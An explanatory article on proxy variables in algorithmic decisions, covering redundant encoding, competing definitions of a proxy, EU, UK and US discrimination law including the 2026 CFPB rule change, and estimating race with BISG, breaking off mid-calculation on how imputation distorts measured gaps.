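# Proxy variables in algorithmic decision-making: finding them, removing them, and the health-cost algorithm

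## What a proxy variable is, and why deleting race or sex from the data is not enough

A proxy variable is a measurable quantity that carries information about something else, often something that nobody recorded or that a decision-maker may not use. The term comes up when banks, employers, hospitals or public agencies use statistical systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place on a training course. Discrimination law restricts how far such decisions may depend on race, sex, age, disability and some other traits, which lawyers call protected characteristics. A system with no record of anyone's race can still treat people differently by race, because other facts in its data carry the same information. The usual example is home address, since in a city with segregated neighbourhoods a person's postcode is strong evidence of their ethnicity.

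### From data to a decision

A developer starts with training data, which are records of past cases whose outcomes the organisation already knows. A lender's records might list each past borrower's income, debts and postcode, and whether they repaid. Income, debts and postcode are the inputs, and repayment is the target, or label. In training, the developer fits a formula that estimates the target from the inputs. The formula then gives each new applicant a score, such as 0.85 for an estimated 85% chance of repayment, and the lender approves the loan if the score is above a threshold.

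*Classification*, a chapter of a leading textbook on fairness in machine learning, derives the threshold from the cost of mistakes. The best threshold is one half if a wrong approval costs the bank as much as a wrong refusal, and higher if a wrong approval costs more. The threshold therefore reflects the bank's priorities as well as the data, and it has a large effect on how groups fare.

Proxies can enter this process through the inputs or through the target. An input proxy is a variable given to the system that carries information about a protected characteristic, as postcode does for race. A target proxy is a measurable outcome that the system predicts in place of the one that matters. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a company that wants to find good employees and defines good as "rarely late".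 If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they will be late more often, and the system will rate them lower even if they do the job better. Reviewing the inputs would not reveal this fault, because it lies in what the company chose to predict. A US health-care algorithm that predicted cost in place of medical need had the same kind of fault.

People sometimes also use "proxy" to mean an estimate of a person's race, which causes some confusion. Many US lenders and agencies hold no record of race, so they cannot directly check their own decisions for racial gaps. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workaround, which is to estimate each person's race from their name and address. This estimate is a tool for testing a system and need not be an input to it, so "imputed group membership"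 is a clearer name.

### Deleting the group column

The obvious way to stop a model from using race is to leave race out of its data, which researchers call unawareness, or fairness through unawareness. In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, living in two postcodes. It approves anyone with a score of at least 0.80. Within each postcode, the two groups repay at the same rate.

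| Postcode | Group A | Group B | Repayment rate, both groups | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 90% | 0.90 | Approve |
| South | 100 | 400 | 70% | 0.70 | Refuse |

Deleting the group column changes nothing, because the score already depended only on postcode. The bank still approves 400 of the 500 applicants in group A (80%) and 100 of the 500 in group B (20%).

Across both postcodes, 86% of group A and 74% of group B would repay. That is a difference of 12 points, but the approval rates differ by 60. The threshold causes the wider gap because everyone in South falls below it, including 280 members of group B who would have repaid. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, prove more generally that the approval gap can exceed the gap in outcomes even when the scores are accurate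 on average for both groups, because the approval gap depends on how many people in each group clear the threshold.

In this example, postcode predicts repayment in its own right, and equally well for everybody, so the bank is arguably not using it as a stand-in for group. Suppose instead that the same people live in the same places, but group A repays at 90% and group B at 70% wherever they live. Postcode is now irrelevant to repayment once group is known. A model that includes the group column approves all of group A and none of group B. If the bank deletes that column and retrains the model, postcode becomes useful, but only because it helps predict group. The best available estimate is 86% for North, where most people belong to group A, and 74% for South. The bank again approves North and refuses South, so it again approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

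Banning postcode as well may not help for long. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, points out that if the law forbade ZIP code and attendance at a women's college as inputs, a model would learn to use other variables that correlate with race and sex, perhaps slightly less well, and then others if those were banned too. This can happen without anyone intending it. The law restricts the use of race and sex even where they help to predict an outcome, and in those cases anything correlated with them will help too. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, go further and argue that if the target itself is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

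Unawareness can still reduce disparities, though. In the second version of the example, deleting the column narrowed the approval gap from 100 points to 60. Höltgen and Oliver found that it also narrowed the gap in real data. They trained pairs of models, with and without the protected characteristic, on two US census datasets and one Swiss employment dataset. Leaving the characteristic out cut the gap in favourable predictions by roughly 15% to 80%, and accuracy never fell by more than 1%.

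Part of the reason is that logistic regression, a very common kind of scoring formula, applies one fixed penalty to every member of the lower-scoring group. The same penalty that moves a probability from 95% to 90% moves one from 68% to 50%, so it has the most effect near the threshold. In a simple model of New York incomes that used only education and sex, women needed the equivalent of a master's degree to be classed as high earners, while men needed an associate's degree. Dropping sex lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 69.9%. This is a good argument against including sex without a reason, but a much weaker argument for doing nothing more than removing it, since a 15% cut leaves 85% of the gap in place.

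### Redundant encoding

The standard name for the underlying problem is redundant encoding, and the usual citation is Barocas and Selbst's 2016 law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They use the term for cases where "membership in a protected class happens to be encoded in other data". They explain that the problem is hard to fix because criteria that are relevant to a sensible decision can also be reliable indicators of group membership, so withholding them discards information that the decision-maker had good grounds to use. Postcode is such a criterion in the first version of the loan example.

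The term "redundant encoding" goes back at least to 2011, when Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, listed discrimination based on it among the practices they wanted to prevent. They describe it as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", their name for unawareness. They give the example of Facebook, where deleting the fields for a user's sex and for whether the user is interested in men or women would almost surely not hide that a man is gay. An earlier study had found a way to predict this from the stated preferences of his male friends. They treat redlining, which means denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, as a well-known form of the same thing. They add that the encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it is there.

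### Correlation, AUC and calibration

Correlation is one measure of how much a variable reveals about group membership. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation between the two. In the loan table, the correlation between living in North and belonging to group A is 0.6.

AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Analysts can use AUC to test for proxies by making group membership the target. In random pairs with one person from each group, only the member of group A lives in North 64% of the time, and the two tie on postcode 32% of the time. Postcode alone therefore predicts group membership with an AUC of 0.80.

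A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. In the first version of the bank, the score is calibrated because 90% of the applicants who score 0.90 repay in each group. In the second version it is not, because everyone in North scores 0.86, but 90% of group A and 70% of group B there repay.

Calibration can therefore expose some proxies, but passing the test is weak evidence of fairness. The first bank passes despite a 60-point gap in approvals. According to *Classification*, ordinary training tends to produce calibration across groups if the data contain group membership or allow a model to predict it. The test also compares scores only with the recorded target, so a system can be perfectly calibrated even when that target is a poor substitute for what matters.

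### Single and combined proxies

A single proxy reveals group membership by itself. A combined proxy does so only together with other variables, which makes it much easier to miss. Another invented population of 1,000 lives in two cities, each with a river. Group A lives mostly on the north bank in East City and mostly on the south bank in West City.

| City | Bank | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
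| East | North | 230 | 20 |
| East | South | 40 | 210 |
| West | North | 30 | 220 |
| West | South | 200 | 50 |

Someone can guess a person's group correctly 54% of the time from the city alone, 52% from the bank alone, and 86% from both. An analyst who checked each column separately would conclude that neither is a proxy.

Many weak predictors can also add up to a strong one, even with no special pattern between them. *Classification* uses the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such fact is nearly useless for guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many of them. Suppose the variables are independent and each follows a bell curve in both groups, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. With *n* variables and groups of equal size, the best guess is right with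 probability Φ(0.1 × √*n*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One variable gives 54%, a hundred give 84% and four hundred give 98%.

The textbook conclusion that group membership becomes almost certain as the data grow depends heavily on the independence assumption, and real variables often overlap. Cheng and colleagues tested this on the health records of about 5.2 million US patients who had reported their own race. A model using only names and addresses predicted race with an average AUC of 0.893 across racial groups. Adding more than 1,000 other variables, including insurance, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures, raised the AUC only to 0.907, far short of near-certainty. Without names and addresses, the other variables never predicted race as well as those two did alone.

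Still, that is only one kind of data. Cheng and colleagues cite other work in which models predicted race from X-ray images with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, and from clinical notes with an AUC as high as 0.83. More than 40 physicians could not tell patients' race from the same notes. The paper also cites a study of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP code did, so intuition about which variables are proxies can be badly wrong.

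How well the rest of the data predicts a protected characteristic varies widely between datasets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to make this prediction in several datasets that fairness researchers often use. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a dataset about incomes, and only 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables, which they used to predict employment.

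Ceccon and colleagues then tested the effect of a faulty target as well. To simulate label bias, meaning error in the target that differs systematically between groups, they relabelled a fifth of the high-income women in Adult's training data as low earners. They tested the resulting models against the original labels. The share of actual high earners whom the model identified had been 8 points lower for women than for men, and the gap grew to 21 points. Relabelling the disadvantaged group in Folktables in the same way left a 5-point gap unchanged. A model cannot confine the error to one group when the inputs barely separate the groups. These datasets differ in many other ways, so a follow-up within each dataset provides better evidence. The false labels did less damage as the researchers removed, one by one, the columns most correlated with the protected characteristic.

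A high AUC of this kind shows only that the inputs could stand in for group membership. Weerts and colleagues call this proxy capacity and distinguish it from proxy use, where the model's predictions actually draw on that information. A model can predict skin colour from face photographs, but not every system built on those photographs puts people at a disadvantage by race. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, says there is no obvious way to determine how strongly a variable must correlate with a protected characteristic to be worrisome, or how relevant it must be to the decision to justify keeping it anyway.

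## Deciding which correlated variables count as proxies

Almost every variable that helps predict something about people also correlates with a protected characteristic. Income correlates with race and sex, and years of work experience correlate with age. Flagging every such variable would leave little to predict with, so testing has to start from a rule about which correlations matter. Researchers, regulators and courts use several rules, which give different answers even for postcode.

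### Correlation and the capacity to reveal a group

The simplest rule is that a variable is a proxy if it correlates strongly with the protected characteristic. The rule is easy to apply once someone has chosen a cut-off, but it doesn't show why the variable is useful.

A broader rule is based on proxy capacity, the extent to which a variable, alone or with others, could reveal the protected characteristic. Capacity can be high for some people even when an overall measure of association is modest. Weerts and colleagues score how much each categorical column in Adult, the income dataset, reveals about sex, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The highest score, for the column on each person's relationship to the householder, was only 0.271. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 listed as wives were women. The score was low because other categories,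 such as "own child", contain many people of both sexes.

A variable's capacity to predict a protected trait is a good reason to investigate it, but not enough reason to remove it, because a model may never use that information.

### Where the predictive power comes from

A different approach is to ask why the variable predicts the target. In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of how credit scoring affects different groups. The Federal Reserve's resulting *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) defines a variable as having a "differential effect" if its contribution to the model's accuracy comes at least partly from serving as a proxy for a demographic characteristic. Three Federal Reserve economists, Avery, Brevoort and Canner, used a narrower definition in *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2010). They were concerned with a variable that may not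 predict repayment within any group and is useful only as "a surrogate for group membership".

A numerical example shows the difference between "in part" and "only". In the earlier example of the bank with two postcodes, 80% of North and 20% of South belong to group A. If group A repays at 90% in North and 80% in South, and group B at 80% in North and 70% in South, then repayment is 10 percentage points higher in North within each group. But a model without the group column can use only the average repayment rates, 88% in North and 72% in South, which differ by 16 points. The other 6 points arise because North has more residents from group A, which repays at a higher rate in both postcodes.

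In a simple linear model, the general formula is:

apparent effect = β + γδ

Here β is the variable's effect among people in the same group, γ is the difference in outcomes between the groups among people with the same value of the variable, and δ is the difference in group A's share between the variable's two values. In the example, β is 10 points, γ is 10 points and δ is 0.6, which gives 16 points.

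The correlation rule depends only on δ. Under the "only" rule, a variable is a proxy if β is zero and γδ is not. Under the "in part" rule, it is a proxy whenever γδ is not zero. Postcode is therefore a proxy here under the "in part" rule but not under the "only" rule.

The Federal Reserve applied its rule to the credit records of 301,536 people, matched with Social Security Administration data on race, sex and age. Its staff built a scoring model from 19 variables, then re-estimated it in two ways that should stop any variable from standing in for race. One version used only non-Hispanic white borrowers. The other used everyone and included race when estimating the weights, but left it out when calculating scores. If the variables had partly been proxies for race, Black borrowers' scores should have changed noticeably. The Federal Reserve reports that their average rose by 0.1 point on a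 scale of 0 to 100, compared with a gap of 28.3 points between Black and white borrowers' average scores in the original model.

The study found a large racial gap in scores but almost no proxying for race. Both findings can hold because the variables predicted repayment about equally well among white borrowers alone, so their predictive power did not depend on their correlation with race. The result applies to scores built only from credit-bureau records in 2003 and 2004, and it could differ for newer scores that use other data.

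The staff did find a proxy effect for age. When they removed it, average scores rose by 1.5 points for people aged 62 or older and fell by 0.4 points for people under 30. They traced most of this to the average age of a person's accounts, a measure of how long that person has had credit. The proxy effect had been helping younger borrowers, which is perhaps surprising. The ordinary model favoured people with short credit histories because it gave less weight to a long history than the age-neutral model did. The Federal Reserve reported that length of credit history still predicted repayment strongly after accounting for age, so it is a proxy for age under the "in part" rule but not under the "only" rule.

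Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, bring a similar idea into legal scholarship. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of that harm, whether or not anyone intends it. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic information because it would probably stop predicting claims if the model included each person's genetic risk. It is not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers, because it would probably predict claims just as well if the model included each person's race.

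They argue that this kind of discrimination deserves separate treatment because it defeats the purpose of some laws. A ban on genetic discrimination is meant to protect people with bad test results even though those results predict illness, and a model that reconstructs the results from shopping habits harms the same people. The risk is smaller if the protected characteristic predicts the outcome only because it tracks something else that can be measured. For example, if race predicts an outcome only because it tracks college graduation, a model with graduation records is less likely to reconstruct race, so more data can reduce proxying as well as increase it.

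Hellman objects that the definition misses the most familiar case. Suppose a lender's model without data on race learns to use ZIP code and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. ZIP code would not count as a proxy, because it also tracks wealth and income and so would still predict repayment after controlling for race. The objection works if a proxy must get its predictive power only from race, which is how Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz. It is much weaker against their actual wording, which omits "only", since ZIP code could easily get some of its predictive power from race.

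Under the looser wording, however, nearly every correlated variable is a proxy to some slight degree, because γ and δ are rarely exactly zero in real data. The definition then needs a minimum size for the effect, and the theory provides no way to choose one.

### Causes, history and intent

Testing whether a variable still predicts the outcome within each group does not account for how the groups came to differ. If past discrimination left one group with less wealth, a variable that measures wealth can easily pass the Federal Reserve's test.

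Causal definitions deal with this by classifying variables by what produced the correlation. Weerts and colleagues describe one from Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), which starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A proxy is a variable that the protected characteristic causes, directly or through other variables, and that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. Proxy discrimination occurs if changing that variable would change the prediction. Suppose that education affects both people's vocabulary and how religious they are. Vocabulary would then carry some information about religion, but it would not be a proxy, because religion did not cause it.

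This definition can also cover a variable that the model barely uses. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that puts a large weight on years of programming experience and almost none on degree subject. Studying computer science leads to more programming experience, so changing an applicant's degree subject would still change the score.

One weakness is that the analyst has to assume the diagram, and people who draw it differently will reach different conclusions. The phrase "chooses to label" also leaves much of the original question unanswered. Some philosophers and social scientists object more fundamentally that no one could change a person's race while holding the rest of that person's life fixed, so it is unclear what "caused by race" means.

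The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, whose account Hellman discusses, defines a proxy as a variable that picks out the people it does because of a chain of events that began with discrimination against the group. The variable need not correlate with group membership today. ZIP code fits this definition in a city with a history of redlining. Hellman points out that the Facebook group does not, because people with a genetic risk would seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them.

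Under the last definition, a variable is a proxy only if someone chose it in order to select for or against the group. The US Supreme Court took this approach to the constitution's equality guarantee in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for civil service jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. Hellman notes that almost no machine-learning system would use proxies under this definition, because developers rarely tell a model to find a substitute for race.

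### Postcode, credit score and length of credit history

The table applies each definition to three common variables. The entries for credit score and length of credit history use the Federal Reserve's results where available.

| A variable is a proxy if… | Postcode, for race | Credit score, for race | Length of credit history, for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| It correlates strongly with the group | Yes, in a segregated city | Depends on the cut-off | Yes |
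| It can reveal the group | Yes, in a segregated city | To some extent | Yes, for people with long histories |
| It predicts only through the group | Probably not | No | No |
| It predicts partly through the group | Possibly; needs a test | No, to any substantial degree | Yes |
| The characteristic causes it | Yes, if race affects where people live | Yes, if race affects income or wealth | Yes |
| A history of discrimination explains the link | Yes, where there was redlining | Plausibly | No |
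| Someone chose it as a substitute | Only with that intent | Only with that intent | Only with that intent |

No variable has the same answer in every row. Credit score is the hardest of the three to classify. None of the 19 variables in the Federal Reserve's model had a correlation above 0.1 with race or ethnicity, so checking them separately would have given a tester little reason to worry. Yet the scores built from them differed greatly by race on average, and under the causal and historical definitions, that gap would be what needs explaining. Length of credit history, by contrast, correlates strongly with age and is partly a proxy for it, but hardly anyone would trace this to injustice, because a 20-year-old has not had time to build a long record.

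### Whether statistics can settle the question

Hellman thinks that all of these definitions describe ways people actually use the word, and that there is no neutral way to choose between them. She argues that the purpose of calling a variable a proxy is to decide whether to treat it as if it were the protected characteristic. That decision depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some characteristics and not others, so a correlation, a causal path or an intention can't settle it alone.

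In her own account, a variable counts as a proxy when the protected characteristic is among the causes of the treatment and using the variable conveys a similar message to using the characteristic itself. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same thing as rejecting women, so attendance there is a proxy for sex. A university preference for applicants whose parents did not attend college is not a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students, because it does not demean anyone the way a racial preference might. She considers ZIP code a closer case, but a plausible proxy for race because people still associate lending exclusions by area with redlining.

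The main difficulty with this answer is combined proxies. A mixture of fifty browsing habits might identify women as reliably as attendance at Wellesley, but nobody associates that mixture with women, so excluding people because of it expresses nothing in particular, even though the applicants lose the job in both cases. Hellman's more general point still holds, because someone who thinks the two cases should be treated the same is making a moral argument about what the law is for.

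*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that courts have never had a consistent definition of a proxy, and that developers have inherited the power to decide by intuition. In *Rice v. Cayetano*, the Supreme Court struck down a Hawaiian rule that let only descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. The Court held that ancestry was a proxy for race even though the overlap was imperfect, since some white residents qualified and some Polynesians did not. In a 2023 opinion, by contrast, Justice Clarence Thomas relied on an imperfect overlap to conclude that laws to help freed slaves after the Civil War were race-neutral, because not every Black American had been enslaved.

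The article adds that developers do something similar when they remove ZIP code but keep other variables that correlate with race just as much. It also questions whether statistical methods can cleanly separate race from its proxies, since officials have long used facts such as ancestry and birthplace to decide a person's race.

This criticism of unexplained choices is persuasive, but it gives testers no alternative rule and understates how much statistics can contribute. Statistics can test whether a credit variable predicts repayment equally well among white borrowers, and the Federal Reserve's answer should change some people's minds about that variable. A sensible procedure is to use capacity to decide what to investigate, measure how much predictive power depends on the group, and then record the reasons for keeping or removing each variable so that others can challenge the judgement.

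### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU and UK

The legal question is narrower than the philosophical one, and the answer depends heavily on the country. EU and UK law distinguish direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It generally has no such defence to direct discrimination, even if its intentions were good. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

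Weerts and colleagues argue that some proxies are direct discrimination, which would remove the justification defence. Most writers on algorithms assume that proxies fall under indirect discrimination. Under their proposal, a proxy counts as direct discrimination if it is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic and had a significant influence on a worse outcome for the person. Pregnancy is the standard example of such a link, and the Court of Justice has treated decisions based on pregnancy as based on sex.

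UK courts ask whether the criterion a rule uses corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. Everyone the rule disadvantages must have the characteristic, although the rule need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The leading case, *James v Eastleigh* (1990), concerned a swimming pool that let people in free once they reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The only people disadvantaged relative to the other sex were men aged 60 to 64, so the policy was direct sex discrimination.

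The Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible. In 2021 it indicated that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require head coverings. Such a ban could also affect someone wearing a large political badge, so it does not correspond exactly to religion.

Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that a statistical association, however strong, is not enough for direct discrimination. The person must be able to say that, but for their protected characteristic, their result on the criterion would have been different. They also think a combination of variables could qualify. If a school used to admit only boys, a requirement to have attended it and to be above a certain age might exclude every woman.

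They acknowledge that no court has explicitly stated this requirement, and that judges have tended to decide such cases intuitively. Even if they are right, the argument probably covers few of the proxies that a model learns from data. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not establish a person's ethnic origin, so postcode is very unlikely to do so. Length of credit history would also fail the UK test, because a short history disadvantages recent immigrants of any age. Credit scores have no exact link with race either. A challenge to any of the three would normally have to allege indirect discrimination, and the organisation could try to justify using the variable.

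### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the US

US law has a similar pair of concepts, but disparate treatment is much narrower than direct discrimination in Europe. It generally requires explicit use of the protected characteristic or intent to discriminate. A proxy can meet that standard if someone chose it to discriminate, as with redlining. In a 1993 case about a worker fired shortly before his pension vested, the Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though the two correlate. It added that the answer would differ if an employer targeted people by pension status because it assumed they were older.

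An unintended proxy therefore usually falls under disparate impact. As Prince and Schwarcz describe the test, the claimant first shows that a neutral practice disproportionately affects a protected group. The organisation must then show that business necessity justifies the practice. Even then, it may lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have achieved the same aim.

Definitions of a proxy have directly affected this test. The Federal Reserve's report said that a statistically sound credit score would probably have a sufficient business justification, but might still contain avoidable disparate impact if a variable's predictive power came "primarily" from serving as a proxy. That standard is stricter than the "in part" rule the report used in its statistical work.

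The federal regulator for credit has abandoned disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through rules known as Regulation B. An older version of those rules referred to an "effects test" for practices that cause unequal results without discriminatory intent. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, effective 21 July, that removed the test and declared that the act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports about 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed.

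The CFPB had already changed its practice by then. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Lenders must follow the revised rule unless a court sets it aside, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog.

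The change is part of a wider federal policy. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a commentary by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule. Prince and Schwarcz noted in 2020 that people could bring disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws, and an order to agencies does not repeal those laws.

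The administration still uses the idea of a proxy, however. Hellman cites a July 2025 memorandum in which the attorney general warned universities and other recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria such as "lived experience" are unlawful if an institution uses them to favour or disfavour a protected group intentionally. Here the administration is applying the intent definition, mainly to attempts to increase diversity.

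Two lawsuits are challenging the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, DC in May (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The Washington plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and thinks the justices may well agree with the CFPB, because the act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

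## Obtaining data on protected characteristics to test against

Most ways of recognising a proxy require knowing who belongs to which group, but many organisations don't have this data and some are not allowed to collect it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains that US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, with home mortgages as the main exception. The ban makes it harder for lenders to discriminate deliberately, but it also makes accidental discrimination harder to detect.

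### Asking people directly

Self-reported data on protected characteristics are usually the best to use if an organisation already records them. Researchers judge other methods against self-reports, and an analyst who has one for each person can test any variable or combination of variables as a proxy. Self-reports are less suitable for studying how loan officers react to an applicant's appearance, since an officer may see an applicant's race differently from how the applicant reports it.

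The main problem is missing answers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government backed loans to small businesses through the Paycheck Protection Program, and reporting race was optional for borrowers. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found race reported for only 933,645 of about 4.78 million loans, or 20%.

Missing answers distort the results more if they depend on the outcome. Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B, and later asks all of them which group they belong to. If 40% of approved applicants reply but only 20% of refused ones do, the approval rates among those who reply are 89% and 67%, so the lender measures a gap of 22 points when the true gap is 30.

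A voluntary survey of a sample costs less and intrudes on fewer people than asking everyone, and the organisation can spend the savings on chasing replies. It can also keep the answers away from the staff who make decisions. But a random sample of 1,000 people contains only about 50 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population. An approval rate near 50% for that group would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to detect most gaps. A small survey is more useful for checking the accuracy of another method.

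### Statistics offices and trusted third parties

A national statistics office may already hold the data on protected characteristics that an organisation lacks. The organisation sends its records to the office, which links them to its own and returns only totals, such as the number of people from each group in each postcode. Nobody at the organisation learns any individual's ethnicity this way. Auditors of a Dutch student-grant system used group totals from the national statistics office.

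The drawback is that the analyst must decide in advance which totals to request. In the earlier example of two cities with a river, separate tables by city and by river bank would miss the combined proxy. Each added variable also multiplies the number of cells, leaving fewer people in each, and statistics offices commonly withhold cells with very few people.

A trusted third party could avoid this limit by holding the linked records and running the entire analysis. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, recommend this approach for insurance, drawing on UK government work on "data intermediaries". The insurer would receive the results but not any individual's race. They argue that this would in many cases be more reliable than estimating race, which is plausible, but they do not test it. Someone would still need to hold accurate data and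 have a legal right to link them.

### Estimating race from surname and address

If none of these options is available, an analyst can impute group membership from names and addresses. The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB used it for years to check car loans and other non-mortgage credit, and Xin and colleagues report that draft insurance rules in Colorado would allow inferences of this kind. It works as follows:

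1. Look up the person's surname in a census list, which gives the share of people with that name who belong to each group. In the list the CFPB used, for example, 73% of people named Smith were non-Hispanic White.
2. Find the small census area that contains the person's address, or use the ZIP code if the address is imprecise.
3. For each group, find the share of its entire national population that lives in that area.
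4. Multiply the surname share by the area share for each group.
5. Divide each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Here is an invented case with two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the group's national population living in this area | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Surname share × area share | 0.006% | 0.012% |
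| Combined estimate | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The surname alone pointed to group A, but adding the address changed the estimate to group B. The second row shows the share of each group that lives in the area, not the make-up of the area. If the country has 90 million members of group A and 10 million of group B, this area contains 9,000 and 3,000 of them, so it is 75% group A. Living there is still evidence for group B, because a member of group B is three times as likely to live there. The surname figure already accounts for group A being larger.

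The multiplication in step 4 is valid only if surname and area are unrelated within each group. Relatives who share a name and live near each other break this assumption. Broad categories can also break it. As *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out, the US census puts people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese origin into one group, although their surnames differ and they may well live in different places.

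### How often the estimates are wrong

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications with reported race. The AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, but only 0.68 for American Indian and multiracial applicants. The CFPB had excluded about 12% of the original sample, nearly all because the applicant's surname was not on the census list.

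A high AUC is compatible with many wrong labels. Xin and colleagues compared estimates with the self-reported race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. They used a version that adds first names and gave each person the most likely label. Their counts imply these rates:

| Self-reported group | Labelled correctly | Wrongly labelled White |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | – |
| Hispanic | 79% | 13% |
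| Black | 65% | 32% |
| Asian | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 41% |

The paper reports 74% accuracy for Black voters, but that is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. Someone who wants to know how many Black voters the method misses needs the 65% figure.

Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, found a similar pattern among 981,288 voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. BISG labelled 28% of non-White people as White and could not score about 10% of the records. Their method, a neural network that processes names letter by letter, reduced the 28% to 17.8%. All three work for the company that developed the network. They retracted an earlier comparison that put BISG's error at 41.8%, because that figure came from a different experiment.

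In Greenwald and colleagues' study of relief-loan borrowers, BISG missed about half of those who called themselves Black. Part of that error comes from their procedure, which drew each label at random according to the estimated probability instead of choosing the most likely one. They also found that BISG was more likely to miss Black borrowers in higher-income areas and more likely to label other borrowers Black in poorer areas.

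Turning probabilities into firm labels adds another error. Some analysts count a person as Hispanic only if the estimate is at least 80%. In the CFPB's mortgage data, this rule gave a count of 8,314 Hispanic applicants when there were 11,073, an undercount of 25%. Adding up the probabilities instead gave 11,516, which is 4% too high. An analyst who needs totals should therefore keep the probabilities.

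### How imputation distorts a measured gap

Wrong labels mix the groups together. Suppose a lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and the labels are right for 90% of the people labelled A and 75% of those labelled B. If the errors have nothing to do with approval, the measured rates are:

labelled A: 0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 60% = 78%

labelled B: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 80% = 65%

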